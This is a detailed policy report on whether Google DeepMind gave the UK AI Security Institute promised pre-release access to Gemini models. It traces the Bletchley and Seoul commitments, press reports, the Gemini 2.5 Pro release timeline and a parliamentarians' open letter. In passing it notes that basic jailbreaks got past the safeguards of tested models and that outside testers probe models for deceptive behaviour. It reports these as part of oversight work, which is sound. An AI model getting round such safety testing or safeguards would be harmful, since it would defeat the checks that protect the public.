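# Whether Google DeepMind gave the UK AI Safety Institute promised pre-deployment access

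## What did Google DeepMind promise the UK about access to its models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone mount a cyber-attack or build a biological weapon. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute, as the government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament by the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan.

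Google DeepMind is Google's London-based AI laboratory. It is led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models. In 2023 the UK government repeatedly named it among the companies that had agreed to let Britain examine their models, and in 2025 a group of parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise. Whether it did depends on what it promised, and the public record contains several versions. The strongest versions come from ministers and officials describing what the companies had agreed to.

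### Why test before release

If a dangerous capability is found only after a model's release, people have already had the chance to misuse it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, made the case for testing before release to MPs on 8 November 2023, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said developers cannot tell what a model will be able to do before they have built it, and private companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, but companies were now in a race. Clifford expected heavy commercial pressure to release GPT-4's successor early, because a model has no customers while it is being tested. Emran Mian, a senior official who gave evidence with him, added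 that companies should not mark their own homework, a phrase he borrowed from the prime minister.

Clifford wanted fairly modest access. The institute wanted to use each model in the form the public would get. That meant a chatbot if the company planned to offer one, and fine-tuning (extra training on specialised data) if customers would be able to do that. It was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. The companies would also agree not to use the institute's questions in any future version of the model, so that the testing would not teach the model anything dangerous.

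### "Early or priority access", June 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the first of the promises at London Tech Week on 12 June 2023. He said in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the government was working with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

The phrase "early or priority access" is ambiguous. Early access suggests a model that the public does not have yet, but priority access could mean preferential access to a model already on sale. Sunak named no model and no date. He said the purpose was to build better evaluations and understand the technology, and a released model would serve that purpose reasonably well. He was also describing the companies' commitment in his own words rather than theirs.

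By 26 October he was saying that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Clifford's evidence two weeks later left it unclear whether formal agreements were in place. He described terms in "the agreements that we have" with companies, but also said that access agreements with the three labs "are being negotiated", and called them hugely complex because of the commercial and security interests involved. The companies may well have given some access before the agreements were final.

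### Google DeepMind's own letter, October 2023

Google DeepMind stated its position in writing in the same week as Sunak's October speech. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked it in September to describe its practices in seven areas of safety, and the government publicised the leading developers' answers in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The long reply from Google DeepMind (2023) mostly covers internal procedures, such as review councils, security teams, watermarking and plans for testing dangerous capabilities.

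Google DeepMind wrote that it was collaborating with the Taskforce on several priorities, "including on structured model access for selected researchers". Structured access generally means using a model through a controlled interface, without receiving a copy of it. The company also said that it was "providing structured access to one of our leading models" to improve evaluation methods and build outside expertise. It did not name the model or the researchers. The singular and the present tense suggest an arrangement already running for one existing model, rather than a standing offer covering future ones.

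Google DeepMind did not promise in the letter to show a government any model before release. It came closest in a passage on monitoring, where it wrote that red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) and evaluation "need to be applied both before and after release". It was describing good practice, and it did not say who should do the testing. The company also said that it worked with evaluators outside Google, and it listed "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" among the precautions it might adopt for riskier models in future. A reader in government could have found this encouraging, but as a description of what the company had already agreed to, the letter fits "priority" access much better than "early" access.

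### The Bletchley testing statement

A bigger claim dates from 2 November 2023, when Sunak chaired an afternoon session for AI companies and a group of like-minded governments, without China. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what a meeting agreed.

The companies on its list are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind is listed separately from Google, so it endorsed the statement in its own name as well as through its parent. The separate listing explains why the list has ten names when Clifford counted nine companies.

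The wording it endorsed is soft. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for safety testing, and that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed". The key sentence on outside testing is about governments, which "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their countries. Those tests should also take place before and after deployment.

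So governments took responsibility for seeing that external tests happen, but no company accepted a duty to hand over a model. The statement does not use the word "access", set a notice period or define deployment. The new institute's first milestone was to be ready in time to assess the next generation of models, but that target bound only the institute.

The statement still has some value as a commitment. Outside testers cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and a company that has endorsed such tests would struggle to justify refusing every request. The statement also refers to models developed within a government's own country, which gives Britain a stronger claim to access from Google DeepMind than from any other developer listed, since the others have their headquarters abroad.

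Sunak described the same session in stronger terms. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said governments and companies had reached "a landmark agreement" and would work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The trade publication UKTN (2023) noted the same day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

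Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI all welcomed the institute in general terms that day, but none of them mentioned access to their models. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Hassabis said that good safety tests would need "a collective effort from governments, industry and civil society" and that he was excited to see the institute launch, but he did not mention his company working with it. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute. In the separate release announcing the institute, Altman looked forward to working with it. The UK government listed Google DeepMind at the top of that release among those "agreeing to partner with the institute", but the only partnerships described further down are with the American institute and the government of Singapore.

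Clifford was much firmer when he spoke to MPs. He told them that the companies "agree that before they release the next generation of their models" they will work with governments, including national security bodies, to test those models for the most extreme risks. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford referred her to the statement and said that in it "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". The published statement contains no such sentence. When the committee's chair asked whether every developer at the summit had signed up to give access, Clifford replied, "All nine of the companies signed up."

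He also said that the agreement was "non-binding" and that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered it in good faith. Donelan likewise told the committee, in its *Oral evidence* of 13 December 2023, that companies had voluntarily joined a "landmark agreement at Bletchley Park to allow for pre-deployment testing".

### The Seoul commitments

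Google next made commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which opened on 21 May 2024 (some later news reports wrongly give February). Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single signatory. These commitments are also voluntary, but they are better evidence of a promise than anything from Bletchley because they list what the companies themselves "will" do.

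Two of the eight paragraphs in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) concern outside testing. Under paragraph I, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, "their home governments", or other bodies those governments think suitable.

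A note at the end defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google, the company named in the official text, that is the United States. The British institute could still take part as an independent evaluator or as a body the US government considered suitable. Either way, Google's firm duty is to assess the risks itself before deployment, with outside testing only where it considers that appropriate.

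Paragraph VIII of the commitments says companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that involved no government could comply by saying so, but saying nothing would be harder to defend. This is one reason the parliamentarians who wrote to Google in 2025 relied on the commitments.

The companies also said they would follow the current best practice of "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models for severe threats. This is the closest the document comes to an unqualified promise of outside testing, but it doesn't specify when the testing should happen or which outsiders should do it.

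### Was there ever a firm promise?

After Politico reported in 2024 that several leading labs had not given the institute models before release, people who follow AI policy argued online about what the companies had promised. Sceptics looked for the commitment that had supposedly been broken. They found Sunak's speech, which they thought ambiguous, and the testing statement, in which no company commits to submitting future models to the institute. Sunak had an obvious interest in making his summit sound productive. The sceptics added that companies have less reason to keep their promises if critics also attack them over promises they never made.

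Those on the other side inferred a spoken agreement. They doubted that a prime minister would announce such a deal, with the companies in attendance, if nobody had agreed to it. Some had heard from people in the field, including staff at the institute, that the commitments were real. When reporters asked the companies about broken promises, the companies did not deny having made any, though that would have been the easy answer.

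People disagreed about how much that silence proves. Contradicting a prime minister in public is awkward, especially while negotiating with his officials. Others replied that a company that knows the government is relying on a promise should correct the government if it is mistaken, and should not keep the ambiguity for later use.

Clifford's testimony is better evidence than the silence. He had helped prepare the summit, he spoke to a parliamentary committee within a week of it, and he volunteered that the deal was unenforceable, which he is unlikely to have done if he wanted to oversell it. The companies therefore probably did agree to something about testing before release. But Clifford also attributed a sentence to the published statement that it does not contain, so his testimony is not reliable on the exact terms. He said the deal covered "the next generation" of models, which he expected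 in 2024, whereas Sunak said it covered "new AI models" and gave no end date.

Google DeepMind's later account of the Bletchley summit does not support the claim that it made a firm promise. In *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published the day before the Seoul summit, its general counsel, Tom Lue, listed Bletchley's results: the declaration on AI risks, the new safety institutes and an international scientific report. He did not mention any agreement on testing.

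British officials and politicians also described the promise differently. In May 2024, the Commons science committee wrote of developers refusing access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, according to a notice on Wired-GOV. A ministerial statement on the Seoul summit, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*, said only that the companies had accepted "the principle that states have a role in testing the most advanced models". In January 2025, more than a year after Bletchley, the government was still working to secure access agreements with developers for testing before and after deployment, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. This suggests that it did not already have a firm promise from each of them.

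### What Google DeepMind could be held to

These texts and speeches yield five standards, running from the loosest to the strictest.

1. Google explains publicly how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models. This is paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, and Google could meet it without giving Britain any access.
2. Google assesses the risks of each frontier model before deploying it, and considers outside results where it thinks that appropriate. This is paragraph I, and it too requires no British access.
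3. The institute, or researchers working with it, can use a leading Google model for safety research, whether or not the public already has it. The October 2023 letter supports this much, as does the "priority" half of Sunak's June phrase.
4. Outside experts test each new model both before and after deployment. The Bletchley statement supports this as a shared aim, with governments responsible for seeing it done. The experts need not be British.
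5. The institute itself tests new Google models before release. This is the promise as Sunak, Clifford and Donelan described it, and no published text in Google DeepMind's own words goes so far.

Google often releases a public "experimental" version of a model well before the finished product. The stricter form of the fifth standard counts that release as deployment, while the looser form counts only the release of the finished product. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul text defines deployment in a way that settles which is right. Clifford's reasons for testing early favor the stricter form, since they apply as soon as the public can use the model, whatever Google calls it.

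## Did the institute see Gemini models early in 2023 and 2024?

The institute probably had access to at least one Gemini model before the public did. The most likely candidate is Gemini Ultra, the largest model of the first generation, which Google released to paying customers on 8 February 2024. Neither Google nor the government seems to have published when that access began, how long it lasted or what the testers could do with the model. There is even less evidence about the next two generations, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0.

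### The first tests

On 5 February, three months after the Bletchley summit, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote in *Third progress report* that it had started "pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He said the tests would cover misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of models' safeguards. He did not name the companies or models.

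A day later, Tess Buckley (2024) wrote in *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary published by the trade body techUK, that testing had begun for "companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". Hogarth had not linked either company to the tests. Buckley may have had other information, but she described the two as companies that had agreed to testing at the summit, so she may just have picked familiar names from the list of participants.

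The Financial Times named a model that same week. According to Digital Watch's summary of the newspaper's report, *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, the institute was testing existing and unreleased models, "such as Google's Gemini Ultra". The Verge Today's shorter summary, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, reports that the institute had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones like Ultra, which leaves open whether it had started testing Ultra. Both summaries rest on the same newspaper report, so they count as a single source. If the newspaper was right, the institute had Ultra at least a day or so before customers did, and possibly much earlier, because Google had announced the model in early December.

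The companies were impatient with the process. Earle Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, recounted from the same Financial Times report that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Unnamed sources close to the companies pointed out that no one was legally obliged to change or delay a product because of the tests. A government spokesperson replied that where the institute found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". If the companies were still asking how long the tests would take, they had probably not agreed a standard testing period with the institute, so any early access to Ultra was most likely a one-off arrangement.

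The next official statements are vague about how many companies gave early access, as well as which ones. In March the chancellor confirmed that the institute was the first government body to evaluate frontier models "before and after release", according to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024). Hogarth cited that announcement in May, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), but wrote that the institute had tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", whereas in February he had written of models from several companies. The singular may be loose drafting, or it may mean that only one company had given early access by the time of the Budget.

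### What Politico reported in April 2024

On 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan whether the institute had had access to the more advanced models that developers were expected to release soon, and whether developers had changed any models at its request. Donelan said the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, but that she could not say which ones, because this was "highly commercially sensitive information" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

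Two days later Politico published an article headed "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal". The account here is second-hand, based on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (an American nonprofit), a parliamentary report, and passages that readers copied into online forums.

Politico found that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have given the institute access before release. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) described this as access to "its Gemini model", without giving a version number. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta had given no such access, though both were about to release new models. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without letting the institute test them first.

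Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said his company was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and said Meta's main relationship was with the American safety institute. A Meta spokesperson likewise argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. But the Center for AI Safety pointed out that the two governments had already agreed to work together on testing. Others at the labs worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

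Google could have made Clegg's argument too, since it is also an American company. But its AI laboratory is in London, which makes it harder for Google to treat the British government as one foreign regulator among many. That may be part of why Google DeepMind cooperated sooner than Meta did.

### Was Google DeepMind really the only one?

One forum commenter reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models before release. They told the commenter they could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret.

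This is hearsay, with no names, models or dates, but the explanation for the vagueness is reasonable, and staff at the institute would know. Politico's sources were also unnamed, but at least four of them backed the claim about OpenAI and Meta, and Clark's comments fit what the article said about Anthropic.

The two accounts may also be compatible, since Anthropic could have released Claude 3 in March without a British test and still have been sharing its next model by late April. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Stephanie Haven (2024) wrote that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both "followed through" on their pledges by June 2024. That month, Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said it had given the institute the model to test before release. Haven was unsure whether OpenAI, which had shared models after launch, had also done so before. So even if Politico was right about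 Anthropic in April, its finding was out of date within about two months.

A later Financial Times report does little to discredit Politico's 2024 article. In September 2026 the newspaper reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its Mythos 5.1 model before launch, and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Taken literally, that would contradict Politico, because the institute must then have seen Claude 3 early. But Google told TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, so the word "first" is hard to take literally unless Google's early public version of 2.5 Pro did not count as a launch.

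Nobody in this argument denied that Google DeepMind had given early access. The commenter's contacts disputed only the claim that it was alone, and Haven listed it among the companies that had kept their word. Haven's support may not be independent, because Haven cited the Politico article for Clark's remark and may have relied on it for Google DeepMind too. But the Financial Times had reported access to Ultra two months before the Politico article, and Google had no obvious reason to leave a false report of its own cooperation uncorrected. Google DeepMind therefore probably did give some access before release.

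### Which Gemini models?

Gemini Ultra is the only version these reports identify. Google had released a smaller first-generation model, Gemini Pro, in December 2023, about a month after ministers set up the institute, and no source mentions British access to it before release. The institute was apparently measuring model performance around that time, since the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a baseline for late 2023, when models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time. It does not identify the models or state whether they were already public.

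Google's technical reports offer limited evidence. In *Gemini* (2023), on the first generation of models, Google described impact assessments by an internal team, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed. It also described trials of Gemini Advanced, the chatbot that ran on the Ultra model, by power users and security testers, but did not identify a government body among them.

With Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, Google described a more formal External Safety Testing Program. A later report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes how a "small set of independent external groups" run structured evaluations and also try more freely to make the model misbehave. Google generally picks its most capable models for this testing, and those that improve most on their predecessors, which would normally include the flagship of each generation. Google did not name the groups, so the institute may have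 been one of them, or it may have had a separate arrangement with the company.

When Politico referred to Gemini in April 2024, it could have meant Ultra or Gemini 1.5, which Google had announced in February. Gemini 2.0 came out in December 2024, after Politico's article and Haven's, so neither is evidence about it. Any claim that the institute saw Gemini 2.0 early has to rely on Google DeepMind's conduct at the start of 2024, which is weak evidence because it was a single episode under a new and unsettled arrangement.

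The extent of the access is equally unclear. Clifford had wanted the institute to test each model in the form the public would get, including fine-tuning, but none of the reports on Ultra say whether Google DeepMind provided this. "Access" could mean several weeks with a nearly finished model or a few days with an early version, and a tester can learn far more from the first.

### Why outsiders can check so little

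The institute published its first results in May 2024. They covered five models that were already publicly available, which it did not name. It found that even basic jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) worked on them. Hogarth promised to share more about the pre-deployment tests "in due course".

The science committee asked for much more in the same month. It wanted the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, what the tests involved and what the results were. It also asked whether developers had made, or refused to make, changes in response. It wanted the government to name any company that had denied access and give the company's reasons. A full answer would have settled most of the questions about Gemini.

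The committee published the government's reply the following January, after a change of government, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the institute was working with multiple developers, but many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published.

The British institute tests many models without reporting on them individually, but in November and December 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on tests they had run before the release of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. They published nothing comparable on a Gemini model that year. The British institute may still have had early access to one, but the joint reports show that publication was possible, at least when the developer agreed to it.

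The institute has now tested over 30 models and says it has primarily shared its results "within government channels and with AI companies". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of this work, combines results to show general trends. The accompanying summary compares two systems released six months apart and reports that expert testers needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the second one's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute calls them only Model A and Model B, so readers cannot tell whether either is a Gemini model.

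Ministers have kept to the same policy. In January 2026 an MP asked whether four of Google's rivals had given the institute their latest models before release. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since companies don't want competitors to learn about a model months before launch, and attackers could use detailed results to find weak safeguards. But these reasons hardly explain why the government won't confirm, years later, whether the institute had Gemini Ultra before February 2024. A more likely reason is that a list of the companies that gave access would also expose those that refused, and the institute depends on the goodwill of both. As a result, the public has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

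Google DeepMind's fullest statement about this period dates from December 2025, when it announced a wider research partnership with the institute. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". This is good evidence of a continuing relationship, and it suggests that the institute likely tested Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 at some point. But Isaac and Larter did not say that the tests covered every leading model or took place before release. Their statement would still be true if the institute had received a model on launch day or several weeks later.

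## When did the institute get Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google says it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March 2025. It first disclosed this on 29 August, when a Google DeepMind spokesperson answered questions from TIME, and it has not said how long after the release the institute got access. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the account, but it is probably true, since a company under attack over its safety testing has no reason to make up a delay in giving access.

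### The timeline

The day numbers count from the public release.

- 25 March (day 0): Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. In its launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, it called the model its most intelligent yet and noted that it had gone straight to the top of LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote between chatbots' answers. Google published no safety results.
- By 31 March (day 6): Google had opened the model to "all Gemini users", as it put it in Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*.
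- 3 April (day 9): Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release.
- 9 April (day 15): Fortune reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. The reporters, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, added that earlier generations of Gemini had gone to the British institute.
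- 16 April (day 22): Google, which now called the model a "preview", published its first model card. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Google did not mention outside testing in it, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign group's dossier on the release.
- 28 April (day 34): Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included detailed test results. It now referred to "third party external testers" but did not name them.
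- About 6 May (day 42): Google gave developers an updated model, Preview 05-06, two weeks before its annual conference, as it recalled in a conference announcement also titled *Gemini 2.5*.
- June (about day 84): Google made the finished model generally available and published a technical report. It described the outside testing at some length, again without names.
- 29 August (day 157): Google told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, along with Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had shared the model with the institute, after the March release.

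In the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, Google said the outside testers included "civil society and commercial organizations" and that it had paid them for their time. A government institute is neither and would not normally charge a company for testing, so the institute was probably not part of this programme.

Google was more forthcoming about an older model, Gemini 1.5. On 22 April, it told the OECD in a report that "a government body" was among the outside groups that had tested that model (Google, 2025). It did not name the body or say whether the tests came before release. But Google was evidently willing to acknowledge a government test in general terms, which makes its silence about 2.5 Pro that month more notable. One possible explanation is that the institute did not have the model yet.

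### What the tests found on hacking

Google compares its test results with two kinds of threshold. A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below that level as an early warning. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyber-attacks. The model would reach the critical level if its help could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. It had not reached that level, but Google thought that a revision in the next few months might.

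The main evidence came from a set of challenges that test skills such as reconnaissance, building hacking tools and avoiding detection. Twelve are hard, meaning they are pitched at an experienced security professional. The March and May versions each solved four of these, and the score had risen to six by the June technical report. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of many attempts, so the scores measure what the model can do occasionally rather than reliably. The outside testers also found the model much better at cyber tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

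It is unclear whether Google had these results when it released the model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought the thin first card suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing". He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google had finished the tests but was holding back the results until a wider release.

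A passage in the May card gives Bankston's first suggestion some support. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level, so it may have released the new model partly on the basis of the old model's results. That would not be reckless in itself, because Google sets its alert thresholds so that if one model stays below them, models developed before the next round of tests should not reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach it. But if Google did rely on this reasoning, the hacking results for Gemini 2.5 Pro may have come in after its public release.

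Google's statements don't settle when the institute got the model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that built the model, but Google's documents don't make clear whether the term covers the hacking tests.

### The "experimental" defence

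Doshi told TechCrunch that Google makes limited experimental releases to collect feedback and improve a model before the production launch. She said Google had already run safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card describing them when the production version came out. Two weeks later, after the first card appeared, a spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

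Staged release is a sensible way to limit harm, because a flaw found early affects fewer people. Google said in the report to the OECD that it tests a model internally, then gives it to trusted testers outside the company, then opens it to "a small portion of our user base".

Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to far more people than that. TIME reported that within days of the launch Google had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, and that the company explained on X, "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". TIME did not report how many of them used it. But the people most likely to misuse a model would be among the first to try it, and the "experimental" label did not keep them out.

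Kahn and Nolan noted limits on what users could do with the preview in Google's AI Studio, a website for developers, and in Google Labs. But Google acknowledged in the technical report that AI Studio let people turn its safety filters down or off. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests would still have applied, but some people could use the early version with fewer protections than an ordinary chatbot has.

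The defence also doesn't cover the institute's access, since Doshi was explaining why Google had not yet published a model card. A company that plans to revise a model might reasonably write up its tests later, but this is no reason to keep the model from a government tester in the weeks before 25 March. If anything, an unfinished model is the best one to show a tester, because the developer still has time to fix it. Google does not seem to have given a reason for the delay. The obvious guess is that it was in a hurry, as Clifford had predicted companies would be when he spoke to MPs in 2023.

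### When was the model deployed?

If deployment means letting the public use a model, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and the institute did not have pre-deployment access. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), the PauseAI open letter that the parliamentarians signed, argues that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". Google's launch announcement also supports this reading, since it called the experimental version "our first 2.5 release".

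If deployment instead means general availability, which came in June, the institute may have had pre-deployment access. Google told TIME only that it handed over the model after 25 March, so the handover could have come before or after the June release.

Some evidence suggests that Google uses the word in the second way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), asking whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable model for dangerous capabilities "before public release". Google answered yes for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and linked to the TIME article in which it had admitted the late handover to the UK institute. It did not name the UK institute, though the question gave "UK AISI" as an example answer. OpenAI named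 it in its answer about GPT-5.

The survey also asked about the longest continuous access any external tester had received for pre-deployment testing. Google chose "more than three weeks" and the next option up was "more than five weeks", which implies between three and five weeks. Google added that its testing partners "began testing pre-deployment", gave interim findings before launch and continued testing afterwards. The deepest access it had given any of them was to the model with safety filters off. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the evidence identified the version in question as Preview 05-06.

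But Preview 05-06 was itself a public version. Developers had been able to use it since early May, and an earlier version had been open to everyone since March. Preview 05-06 came out about six weeks before general availability in June, which is enough time for three to five weeks of testing and some interim findings. So when Google described the testing as "pre-deployment" in its survey response, it probably meant before general availability, though it did not define the term.

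There is some evidence against it. Google mentioned external testers in the card of 28 April, about a week before Preview 05-06 came out, so some of them may have started on an earlier version or received the May version before the public did. Google also answered "yes" to a question about public release, which, read literally, would mean that someone outside the company tested the model before 25 March. But in its comment beneath that answer, Google wrote that it had commissioned external testing "for 2.5", without saying when.

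Adopting the later date only partly helps Google. Google acknowledged in the technical report that its external testing programme had covered Preview 05-06 and "did not test the final model candidate" that became generally available. If June was the real deployment, the programme never tested the deployed version, which had the best hacking scores of the three.

Some people who follow AI safety think both dates are too late. They argue that much of the risk arises before public release, when a company's staff may use a powerful model for weeks or months. The survey also covered this, and the answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) range from testing before wide internal use to testing after it. Google DeepMind appears not to have answered.

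### What testing after release can still do

A test after release can still be useful. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so it can add filters, change the model or withdraw it at any time, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights. If the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro in April or May, its findings could have improved the version released in June. They could have been especially useful on hacking, where Google expected that a revision might soon reach the critical level. The institute could also have warned other parts of government about what criminals could now do.

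The institute could not have influenced the decision to release the model in March. Its advice would also have been harder for Google DeepMind to act on, because withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people is much more costly and embarrassing than postponing an unannounced launch.

The value of late access also depends on what the institute received. From 25 March its staff could have used the model through AI Studio like anyone else, so Google's cooperation mattered only if it offered more than that. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the UK institute early versions of GPT-5, candidates for the final version, prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI said this helped the testers find weaknesses more easily. Google told TIME that it had "shared" Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute, which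 could mean similar access or little more than an ordinary developer account.

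## What did the parliamentarians ask for, and has Google done it?

On 29 August 2025, the day Google told TIME about the late handover, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its promises on safety. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it by then, and *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63.

Only 14 of the 63 signatories are MPs. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, two of them as bishops, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The complaint had support across more than ten parties, but no parliamentary committee had investigated it, and Hassabis had no duty to reply.

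The signatories wrote that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to:

- define deployment so that it covers any model the public can use
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models
- state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when they did their testing.

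The parliamentarians did not ask Google to give the institute models before release. Google could have met all three demands and still given the institute each model a month after launch, as long as it disclosed the dates. They also did not mention the Bletchley summit, where ministers said they had secured testing before release. They complained about Google's secrecy because, when they signed, Google had not yet disclosed that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

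### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

The case is strongest on paragraph VIII, under which companies are to explain how, if at all, governments help assess their models. In its background dossier, PauseAI calls it an explicit violation that Google did not say whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked.

Google was probably in breach of paragraph VIII until 29 August, at least in spirit. It gave its answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro five months after release, in an email to a magazine. Google's best defence is that the paragraph sets no deadline and does not call for a separate explanation for each model. The company's report to the OECD, which mentioned a government tester of Gemini 1.5 without naming it, loosely counts as an explanation.

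The letter is a little unfair to Google because it mentions the thin first model card but leaves out the fuller technical report Google had published in June. That report named no testers either, so it does not answer the complaint about governments.

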